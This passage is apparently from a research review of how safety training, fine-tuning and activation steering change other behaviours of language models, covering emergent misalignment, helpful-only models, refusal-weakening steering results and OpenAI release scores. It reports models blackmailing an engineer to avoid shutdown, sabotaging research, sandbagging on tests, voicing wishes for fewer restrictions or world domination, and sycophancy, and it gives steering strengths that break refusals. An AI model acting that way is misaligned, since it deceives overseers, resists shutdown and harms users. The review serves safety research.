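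Hawkins and colleagues call the falls in compliance exaggerated refusal, though refusing is the right response to most of these prompts. The small Qwen model also complied less with harmless requests, which suggests general damage more than caution. In the other models, changes in safety had no consistent relation to changes in general knowledge. Poor translation explains little except perhaps in Irish, where reviewers found 17% of sampled translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language.

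Safety training in one language can also fail to improve safety in another. In *AI Safety Lost in Translation* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on English safety data sometimes brought no improvement in Italian and made some models worse.

### Narrow training that changes a model's character

These experiments measured only whether a model goes along with a harmful request. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a broader change when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

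Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked the copies 44 unrelated questions. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

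Every set of wrong answers led to misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. The correct and wrong sets had the same questions, the same amount of data and answers written by the same model, so this comparison rules out fine-tuning in general as the cause. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than absurd advice, and a person checking the data would be less likely to notice it.

The rate of misaligned answers varies widely. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues reached 40% in a 14-billion-parameter model that stayed 99% coherent. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained two models on each of three sets of bad advice mixed with ordinary chat data. One of the six resulting models gave misaligned answers 18% of the time, and the others almost never did. When Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers in the training data, misalignment appeared once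 25% of the health advice was wrong, but only once 75% of the code was wrong.

Refusal tests are a poor way to detect emergent misalignment. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes, an affected model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help while giving worse answers to open-ended questions. Tests for emergent misalignment can also miss harmful changes. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on programming tasks, and it scored 0% on their main measure of emergent misalignment even though it had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

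The leading explanation is that fine-tuning on bad advice shifts the model toward a character who gives such advice, and the model takes on that character's other habits too. The model has learned from its original training text how different kinds of people talk, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Fine-tuning rewards whatever makes the bad advice more probable, and shifting toward one of these characters is an easy way to do that. Some of the evidence comes from measurements inside the models, where features linked to such characters become more active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also reports that features linked to the usual assistant become less active.

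Other evidence comes from behavior. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers, and the model sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. Because a reward is only a number, the model can't have picked up a malicious tone from example text. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compares different learning schedules and reports no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere, so an unlucky training run is an unlikely cause of the misalignment.

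Milder traits spread in the same way. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models that learned a sycophantic or fabricating character from data on one subject also showed it on other subjects, and these traits carried over more strongly than an evil character did. This may matter more to a developer worried about silent regressions than talk of ruling the world, because excessive agreement is easier to overlook.

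Further training on good data can make a misaligned model pass standard questions without fully removing the misalignment. Wang and colleagues lowered one model's misalignment score to 0.1% by training it on 120 examples of secure code. A similar amount of correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%, though that model remained more likely to write insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives reason to doubt such low scores. It tested three common remedies, including diluting the bad data with good data and training on good data afterwards. The models passed the standard questions but became broadly misaligned again when the prompt resembled the original bad data. The five well-behaved models in *Activation Oracles* were also trained on diluted data, and standard questions can't show whether they have the same weakness.

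### Models trained only to be helpful

Some developers train models to comply with every request, for example to test what a model could do in cybersecurity or biology if it didn't refuse. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) examined five such models, three of them versions of Claude, to see what else the training had changed.

Jinx, a version of a Qwen model, behaved worst. It suggested crimes to users and said it wanted world domination. The helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 had milder and much rarer problems, mostly saying that it wanted fewer restrictions so that it could be more useful. Most models supported users who expressed delusions, perhaps because training them not to refuse had also taught them not to disagree. Most also kept assisting with harmful requests when a system prompt told them not to. Two models often expressed regret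 after a harmful answer, so compliance had apparently not become part of a consistent character.

The helpful-only models were also colder. When a user mentioned a bereavement or a breakup and then asked about something else, many of them just answered the question, while ordinary models nearly always offered sympathy. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, warmth and agreement with false beliefs rose together, but most of the helpful-only models validated delusions despite being less warm, so a cold tone doesn't rule out sycophancy.

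Khursheed and colleagues then trained helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models and saw many of the same problems. As a control, they replaced the relevant examples in supervised fine-tuning with the same amount of harmless data. Compliance with harmful requests stayed low and no severe misalignment appeared. This differs from Qi and colleagues' 2023 result with harmless data, perhaps because the newer study used newer and larger models or because its data was closer to what the models would have written anyway.

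The researchers addressed this by teaching the model a character along with the behavior. They wrote a constitution, a document describing how a helpful-only model should behave and why, and trained the model on questions and answers about it. One variant was also trained on synthetic documents based on the constitution. The resulting models still complied with requests, but they were less misaligned, rarely expressed regret about their answers and were better at following system-prompt instructions to refuse. A check for conditional misalignment found only a small increase in the variant with documents.

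Sycophancy remained despite training meant to reduce it. The synthetic documents, used as a remedy for other side effects, also introduced a new one. Models trained on them more often sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on a test, when good results would have interfered with a goal they had been given. The team found this only because they had included a sandbagging test.

### Training on advice that improves distant behavior

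Training on good advice might improve a model's general behavior, just as training on bad advice about cars can worsen it. Anthropic tried this after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared several fixes. The table gives the share of misaligned actions by Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

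| Additional training | Amount of text | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that avoid the bad action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that also reason about ethics | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same on a larger scale | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

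In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and Claude only talks about it, whereas in the test Claude acts on its own with access to tools. The advice data still worked as well as 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test.

The bigger difference appeared in an automated audit that covered many other situations. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, states that training on scenarios like the test did not improve the audit results. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also trained on test-like scenarios. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. Training on a test can therefore make it useless as a warning, because the score improves while the wider problem remains.

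The experiment doesn't establish that training data should be as different from the test as possible, because the advice data and the test-like data differ both in subject and in how carefully Claude wrote the answers. Claude rewrote each response in the advice data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, but the test-like responses didn't go through this step. Without the rewriting, the advice data gave a misalignment rate of 19%, slightly worse than the 15% from plain test-like data, so the quality of the explanations mattered a lot. Testing a version of the test-like data with rewritten responses would separate the two effects.

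Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text without any conversations, using documents about the constitution and stories in which an AI behaves well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The gains from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. OpenAI reports similar transfer from rewarding beneficial traits. Models improved on dozens of unrelated evaluations, including ones for deception and harmful advice, even when the training covered a single domain. They were also harder to push toward harmful behavior afterwards.

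These results weaken the claim that improving one safety property must worsen another, but they don't rule out other side effects. A model that has learned to reason at length about ethics could start moralizing at users who ask ordinary questions, and an audit of misaligned actions might not detect that.

### Control groups for blaming the target property

Most studies compare a fine-tuned model with the model it came from. That comparison combines several effects, which extra training runs can separate. Let $S_0$ be the original model's score on a non-target property and $S_T$ the score after training for the target property. Let $S_{\text{own}}$ be the score after training on the model's own answers to the same prompts, and $S_N$ the score after training on new answers that are neutral with respect to the target. Then

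$$S_T-S_0=(S_{\text{own}}-S_0)+(S_N-S_{\text{own}})+(S_T-S_N).$$

The first difference is the effect of the training procedure, and the second is the effect of learning unfamiliar text. Only the third, $S_T-S_N$, is the effect of the target property. In Shi and colleagues' data, TruthfulQA accuracy fell by 5 points after warm training. Training on unchanged responses lowered it by 7 points, so accuracy was 2 points higher when the responses were rewritten to be warm.

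The neutral answers have to match the target answers in everything else: prompts, language, format, length and writer. The cold responses that Ibrahim and colleagues used are a weaker choice than neutral ones because coldness may have effects of its own.

Each group also needs several training runs, since a different random seed moved one of Fraser and colleagues' scores by 9 points. Researchers should check that the responses from all groups make sense, and should include some test prompts that resemble the training data, where conditional misalignment would appear. Claims of good transfer need the same groups, because a safety score can rise after almost any fine-tuning, as the small Qwen model's did after training on school mathematics.

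The bad-advice experiment comes close to this design, with three training runs per dataset and correct answers as a neutral group. But GPT-4o had written the correct answers itself, so they probably contained little unfamiliar text, while the wrong answers were far from what it would normally write. Fine-tuning on ordinary human-written data also made GPT-4o slightly incoherent and somewhat misaligned after 5 to 10 steps, so unfamiliar text may contribute to the effect. Researchers could measure how much by also training on correct answers in an unfamiliar style that are as improbable for GPT-4o as the wrong ones.

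## What the inside of the model shows about which side effects to expect

Developers can use control groups to show that training for one property lowered another, but only after training and testing several models. If both properties depend on the same parts of the model, a developer might be able to find the overlap beforehand and know which tests to run. Researchers have looked for such overlap in activations, attention heads and weights. Their findings explain some side effects but are less useful for predicting them.

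### Activations, directions and attention heads

A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations (4,096 of them in Llama-3-8B). Activations depend on the text, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from prompt to prompt.

A direction is another list of the same length. To find one for a behavior such as refusal, researchers usually average the activations from prompts that trigger the behavior, do the same for prompts that don't, and subtract:

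$$v=\bar a_{\text{with}}-\bar a_{\text{without}}.$$

The dot product of a new activation with $v$ then shows how strongly the behavior is present. Researchers can also change the behavior by adding a multiple of the direction while the model runs, which they call steering:

$$a'=a+\alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the behavior and a negative one weakens it.

Two directions overlap if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. Suppose the directions for truthfulness and for compliance with harmful requests each have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3. Steering 5 units toward truthfulness then also moves the activation 1.5 units toward compliance. Whether the model stops refusing depends on how close it already was to complying. Even directions at right angles can affect each other, because later layers combine them nonlinearly.

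An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama-3-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. Researchers find out what a head contributes by switching it off and measuring how the output changes.

### Truthfulness and refusals in Llama-3-8B

*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil et al., 2025) tested two published methods for making a model more truthful. Inference-time intervention (ITI) boosts attention heads linked to true answers, and TruthX adds a direction learned by a separate network. Both made Llama-3-8B more accurate on TruthfulQA but also made it comply with more of the harmful requests in the test sets AdvBench and StrongREJECT. Larger models weren't clearly safer. Under ITI, Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters complied with 26%, 9% and 21% of the AdvBench requests, respectively.

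The researchers then built a simpler method whose strength they could vary. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, using the smallest possible form of LoRA. The matrices $A$ and $B$ are then single vectors, so the added term $BA$ can push activations along only one direction. Steering the opposite way made the model more accurate on questions it hadn't trained on. The table gives percentages.

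| Steering strength | Correct on TruthfulQA | Compliance on AdvBench | Compliance on StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| −1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| −2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| −3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| −4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| −5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

Weak steering has little effect on either accuracy or safety. At −2, accuracy rises by 1.2 points and compliance on AdvBench by 1.4. One step further, accuracy rises by another 4.6 points, while compliance rises by 26 points on AdvBench and 38 on StrongREJECT. A developer who ran the safety tests at −2 and then raised the strength to get more accuracy would miss nearly all of the harm.

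The table is weaker evidence of a conflict between truthfulness and safety than it looks. Even the strongest steering leaves about three quarters of the answers wrong. The researchers report no fluency test at these strengths and no comparison with a random direction of the same size, and a large enough push in any direction might disrupt refusals. ITI and TruthX had the same side effect, which makes a coincidence less likely, but they also change activations while the model runs.

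### Heads that support both refusals and false answers

To explain the side effect, Mahmoud and colleagues switched off one head at a time and measured how far the log-probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer fell. The score for a head is

$$C=I_{\text{wrong}}-I_{\text{right}},$$

where each $I$ is the fall for that answer. If switching off a head lowers the wrong answer's log-probability by 0.5 and the right answer's by 0.1, then $C=0.4$, and the head supports the wrong answer. The researchers repeated the procedure with harmful requests, comparing a refusal with a harmful response. Some of the heads that supported false answers also supported refusals, and steering toward truthfulness weakened both groups.

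They then disabled the top 20 shared heads and strengthened heads that didn't support refusal. Compliance with harmful requests rose sharply. This shows that refusals depend on the heads they changed, but it doesn't show that truthfulness steering weakens refusals through the shared heads. The researchers also searched for refusal heads using 157 requests on which steering had already broken the model's refusals, which biases the search toward heads that steering affects. A more direct test would apply the steering while holding the shared heads at their normal activity, then check whether refusals return. Meng and colleagues came closer to this test when they reset individual neurons.

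The proposed repair protects refusal during fine-tuning. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a small number of active features, to separate signals that a single head mixes together. They selected the features that mattered for refusals but not for false answers. All the combinations of these features form a subspace, which stays fixed throughout training. At each training step, gradient projection removes the part of the gradient that lies in this subspace.

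The team fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on commonsense questions, with and without harmful examples added to the data.

| Training | Compliance on AdvBench, harmless data | Compliance on AdvBench, 10% harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 2.9% | 55.2% |
| LoRA with random features protected | 3.1% | 40.0% |
| LoRA with refusal features protected | 0.6% | 4.0% |

The comparison with random features is good evidence that the choice of features matters. With harmful examples in the data, protecting refusal reduced average accuracy on seven language tasks by less than 2 points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose slightly, so keeping refusals intact didn't require making the model less truthful. But the team tested this protection only on ordinary fine-tuning, not on the truthfulness methods that had weakened refusals.

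### Whether safety has a region of its own

A repair of this kind works only if refusal depends on directions that other training can avoid. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a structure that seems to allow this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse adversarial prompts, then fitted a linear map from its activations before training to those afterward. In later layers, the direction of largest change predicted whether the model would refuse. Directions of smaller change, at right angles to it, responded to features such as role-play or a hypothetical story. In one example, the direction for fictional framing counted slightly against refusal.

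This structure suggests one way that a test set of plainly worded harmful requests could miss a regression. If fine-tuning disturbed only the direction for fictional framing, the model could still refuse those requests but start to answer them when they appear inside a story.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a subspace involved in safety but not in ordinary learning, and found none in five Llama and Qwen models. They extracted the largest directions of the weight change that had turned each base model into an aligned one. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics, harmful responses, and a mixture of the two.

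Harmful training did not depend on those directions more than mathematics training did, as it should have if they were specific to safety. Keeping only the part of an update along them preserved more of both mathematical accuracy and harmfulness than keeping random directions did, and removing that part from the mixed update lowered both. The mathematics update also overlapped more with the harmful update than the alignment update did. In models that had received only safety training, the mathematics update overlapped most with the safety update. Similarly, the activations for two sets of harmful prompts were not always more alike than those for harmful prompts and mathematics problems.

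The two studies are compatible because a refusal direction captures the gap between two clouds of points, while Ponkshe and colleagues compared the clouds' shapes. Two clouds can have the same shape and still sit slightly apart, so a developer may be able to detect refusal along one direction without finding a separate region to protect.

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that filtering out harmful changes is unlikely to work without a comparable loss of usefulness. That seems too pessimistic given the repair above, which cut compliance from 55% to 4% with a small loss of accuracy. The repair used selected features and acted at every training step, whereas they filtered broad directions out of a finished update. They also tested only one useful task, mathematics, so their results don't show how much training for honesty or warmth would overlap with safety.

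### Protection that wears off during training

Even a well-chosen region may not stay the right one. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, consider fine-tuning that starts at right angles to the weight directions on which safety depends. Curvature in the fine-tuning loss can bend the path toward those directions. Under their conditions, the drift grows at least with the square of training time $t$, and the harm grows with the square of the drift:

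$$\text{drift}\propto t^2,\qquad \text{harm}\propto \text{drift}^2\propto t^4.$$

Early in training, doubling the time would therefore multiply the harm by about 16, so the decline would look sudden.

The proof assumes that the original model is exactly optimal for safety, which no real model is. The experiments support the premise that safety is sensitive to relatively few weight directions, but they don't test the fourth-power law. If the argument holds, a fixed refusal subspace would protect the model less as training continues. Mahmoud and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data, so their results don't rule this out.

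A developer could monitor the refusal region as it changes during fine-tuning. Harmful prompts can move away from the region, or the region itself can rotate. *RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes these two changes and measures how much of each task update pushes into the region. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studied three guard models, which screen text for harmful content. The separation between harmful and harmless activations predicted failures better than the distance the activations had moved, so a small movement can do a lot of damage if it brings the two groups together.

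### Side effects of steering

Steering leaves the weights alone, so researchers can study overlap without the forgetting that comes with fine-tuning. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The methods aimed to reduce hallucination (made-up or unsupported claims), bias or refusal. The team then measured the effects on 18 datasets and summarized the side effects as

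$$E=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}(y'_d-y_d)^2},$$

where $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the scores on non-target dataset $d$ before and after steering. Squaring prevents a 10-point gain on one dataset from canceling a 10-point loss on another, as it would in an ordinary average.

Reasoning hardly changed, with average side effects below 2 points whatever the target. Social behavior and moral or political judgments changed most. Removing refusals made models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations, although neither has an obvious connection to dangerous requests.

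Side effects also differed between models. Steering against hallucination shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Even within Llama, two methods with the same target had different side effects: one reduced a second kind of hallucination, and the other made it worse. Successful steering against hallucination usually had few side effects. But in one Llama experiment, it left the model more willing to answer harmful requests, more openly biased and worse at moral judgment, which is consistent with the results of Mahmoud and colleagues.

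Side effects also depended on how strongly the model was steered. The standard setup rejected any steering that changed the model's responses to ordinary instructions too much. Without that filter, steering against refusal or hallucination worked better, but its side effects often more than doubled. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that side effects occur because models pack more features into their activations than the activations have dimensions, so changing one feature changes others.

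In another audit, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), overlap between the steering direction and refusal explains part of the harm. Steering changed how often adversarial prompts succeeded. Removing the refusal component from the steering direction reduced that change but did not fully restore safety. Steering also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

### Persona vectors

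A persona vector is a direction in a model's activation space that corresponds to a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, computed such vectors for sycophancy, hallucination and malice in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A language model uses a short description of the trait to write pairs of opposing system prompts, such as one for flattery and one for candor, along with questions to bring out the difference. The model under study answers the questions under both prompts. The vector is that model's average activation across the responses that show the trait minus its average across those that don't.

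The vector can then be used to screen training data. For each training prompt $x_i$, let $y_i$ be the response in the dataset and $\hat y_i$ the response the model would have given anyway. With $v$ scaled to length 1, the forecast is

$$\Delta P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,\hat y_i)\big)\cdot v.$$

A positive value means the data shifts the model toward the trait. Subtracting the model's own response corrects for prompts that produce high values regardless of the answer.

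The team fine-tuned a Qwen and a Llama model on many datasets. Some datasets displayed one of the traits openly, while others contained errors in subjects such as medicine or mathematics. After training, the shift in activations along a trait's vector correlated with the trait's score at 0.76 to 0.97. Measuring that shift requires a trained model, but $\Delta P$, which the team calculated from the data before training, also predicted the scores well.

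The vectors are less specific than those correlations suggest, because the shift along one trait's vector also correlated with the scores for other traits, at 0.34 to 0.86. Many of the datasets were designed to produce large changes in these traits, which makes a high correlation easier to get than with ordinary data. The method also covers only traits that someone has thought to define.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues also used the vectors to prevent unwanted changes. In preventative steering, the developer adds the trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterward. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training shifts the weights less toward producing it. Follow-up work recommended the method because it preserved scores on the knowledge test MMLU, but didn't test its effect on refusals.

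Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) ran that test on three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. The table shows how the strongest preventative steering affected compliance with harmful requests from HarmBench.

| Model | Training on hallucinated answers | Training on sycophantic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 61% → 22% | 8% → 12% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 72% → 4% | 20% → 14% |
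| Qwen, 14 billion | 91% → 6% | 48% → 48% |

Steering against hallucination changed refusals more than it changed hallucination, which stayed at 70% or higher in every model. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength varied. When steering targeted sycophancy, the direction of the change depended on the test. In the larger Qwen model, compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42% to 59%, while the StrongREJECT score improved. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise.

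The hallucination result is the opposite of Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that steering away from false answers weakened refusals. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, training on hallucinated answers apparently weakened refusals, and the steering may have blocked some of that effect. Knowing that hallucination and refusal share parts of a model is therefore not enough for a developer to predict whether changing one will help or harm the other.

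### Forecasts that don't need the trained model

Most of these studies explain a side effect after it has happened. Mahmoud and colleagues searched for shared heads after seeing refusals fall, and Pan and colleagues compared activations before and after training. The neuron studies by Meng and colleagues and by Tanwar and Atanasova also began with trained models. Such explanations can suggest a repair, but finding an overlap that fits a known regression is easier than predicting which of many overlaps will cause one.

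Some methods can warn of side effects after training starts but before the safety tests. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) computes directions for seven traits from the original model and tracks the activations along them at every saved checkpoint. Springer and colleagues score a finished training run by how strongly its weight change overlaps with the directions on which safety depends. In two small models, the score distinguished most of the risky datasets from the harmless ones after full fine-tuning, but not after LoRA. Because the score requires the trained weights, developers can use it to decide which models to test first, but not which training runs to avoid.

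A few groups besides the persona-vector team have predicted side effects before training. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) compared gradients in the original model to predict whether a vector for malice would also protect against sycophancy during training, and whether a vector for sycophancy would protect against malice. The predictions matched the later results but covered only two traits. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used datasets that looked harmless but carried a hidden preference. They averaged a dataset's activations, added the average to the original model's activations and asked the model test questions. The table shows how often a Qwen model named the preferred item.

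| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are close. The Reagan forecast is in the right direction but far too small, and the New York forecast is wrong. Wang, Xu and colleagues also tried several strengths and reported the best result as the prediction, but a developer may not be able to tell which strength is best before training.

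Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They fine-tuned three models toward each of 24 traits, using 50 example responses per trait, and measured the effect on all the other traits. They ranked the effects by size and compared that ranking with several forecasts, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

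| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the side effects |
|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| Average effect of training the same model toward other traits | 0.58 |
| A system prompt that asks for the target trait | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's judgment | about 0.35 |
| Training on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's prediction about itself | about 0.24 |
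| The reverse effect (training for B, measuring A) | 0.18 |

The second row doesn't use the target trait, which means that much of the predictable change comes from fine-tuning in general. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, tended to drift back toward its base version, the model before assistant training. Across the 24 traits, the average drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base and assistant versions. A developer can measure that difference before any new training, and it may indicate which properties are most likely to worsen.

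Some effects did depend on the target and would have been hard to guess. Training for cooperation made all three models more compliant with harmful requests, although human psychology predicts the opposite. Training a model to claim that it is sentient increased its tendency toward self-preservation.

Activations were a poor guide to these patterns. Hunter and colleagues compared how each training run had shifted activations on neutral prompts in an earlier set of 24 fine-tuned Qwen models. About half of the average shift was common to all the runs. After they removed this shared part, the shifts for traits with opposite effects on behavior were no more opposed than those of random pairs. Only one of the six groups of traits found in behavior also appeared in the activations more clearly than chance would explain. Neutral prompts may not bring out the traits, so a test on prompts that do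 might find more structure.

Using a system prompt is the most practical way in the table to forecast side effects because it requires no fine-tuning. A developer can prompt the current model to show the target trait, then run the full set of safety tests. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) suggests that this could work because prompts that assign a personality also shift the activations that separate harmful from harmless requests, and related traits shift them in similar ways. But prompting and training can have opposite effects, as they did on Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions in the warmth study by Ibrahim and colleagues.

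## What released models show from one version to the next

Researchers tested these forecasts on models they had fine-tuned for the purpose. Several AI companies also publish a new version's safety scores next to the old version's. These records are messier than experiments, but they cover widely used models and show what the developers measured before release. They also include the best-known regression, which OpenAI's own tests failed to detect.

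### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately, then combines them in one model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward to reinforcement learning, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

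An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward takes 10 points off a flattering response, one change adds 6 points for flattery, and another adds 5. With either change alone, flattery still lowers the reward by 4 or 5 points. With both, it raises the reward by 1 point, so training begins to favor it. Testing the changes separately would not reveal the problem.

OpenAI then tested the combined model. The offline evaluations, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the release process.

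OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the model seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the update had added to training. A model that had learned to win approval could be expected to do well on that test, so the result was weak evidence that it gave good advice.

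The only warning came from expert testers. Some thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI went with the favorable numbers over these impressions and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, April 27, the problem with the model's behavior was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good.

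OpenAI wrote this account within a week of the rollback and called its explanation an early assessment. It published no scores and no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the role of the user ratings remains a plausible guess. The failure of the tests is much better established, because OpenAI knew what it had and hadn't measured.

### Gains and losses in the GPT-5 series

OpenAI's later system cards make it easier to follow several properties at once. Most versions in the series have an Instant form, which is more conversational, and a Thinking form, which reasons longer before answering. OpenAI tests them on difficult conversations based on real use and reports the share of responses that don't break its policies.

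The mental health test covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional reliance test covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI created both for the October 2025 update to its default model, described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The table uses scores from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2. Changes are in percentage points, and a plus sign means the new version was safer.

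| New version | Compared with | Harassment | Hate | Sexual content | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, October | August version | +6.2 | +6.6 | +16.9 | +69.3 | +29.8 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | October version | +9.1 | +9.1 | −3.4 | −6.1 | −4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.1 Instant | −6.6 | −9.5 | +1.0 | +11.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5 Thinking | −6.8 | −4.4 | −1.1 | +21.8 | −2.7 |
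| GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | +11.0 | +9.9 | +1.3 | +23.1 | +17.0 |

In three of the five steps, the score for mental health moved in the opposite direction from the scores for harassment and hate. Across the Instant models, the hate score rose from 80.6% to 89.7% and then fell to 80.2%, while the mental health score fell from 94.4% to 88.3% and then rose to 99.5%. These opposite movements may reflect a trade-off, but five steps are too few to rule out coincidence, and the October update and GPT-5.2 Thinking improved all five properties.

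OpenAI released the two forms of GPT-5.2 together and ran the same tests on both, but Instant's score on the hate test fell 9.5 points while Thinking's rose 9.9. More time to reason doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-5.1 Thinking's score on that test had fallen one version earlier.

Closely related properties can also move in opposite directions. GPT-5.1 Thinking's mental health score rose from 46.6% to 68.4%, but its emotional reliance score fell from 81.2% to 78.5%. A model can learn to stop confirming delusions and still encourage a lonely user to depend on it. A developer who treated the mental health score as a measure of overall emotional safety would have missed the decline in the emotional reliance score.

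The same release shows how an average can hide losses. OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 Thinking in 13 categories. It did worse than its predecessor in ten, better in two and the same in one, but its average score only fell from 88.5% to 88.3%. A large gain in the mental health category offset almost all of the decline in the other categories. Without mental health, the average fell by 2 points.

### Fewer caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant

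OpenAI designed GPT-5.3 Instant to give fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends, which is a change in helpfulness and tone. Its safety scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) are mixed, although one might expect this change to make the model comply with more harmful requests of every kind.

| Category | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 65.6% | 83.2% | 92.1% |
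| Violent illicit behavior | 96.2% | 96.5% | 92.6% |
| Sexual content | 93.0% | 92.6% | 86.6% |
| Self-harm | 87.4% | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Graphic violence or injury | 88.9% | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| Hate | 95.9% | 85.1% | 86.8% |

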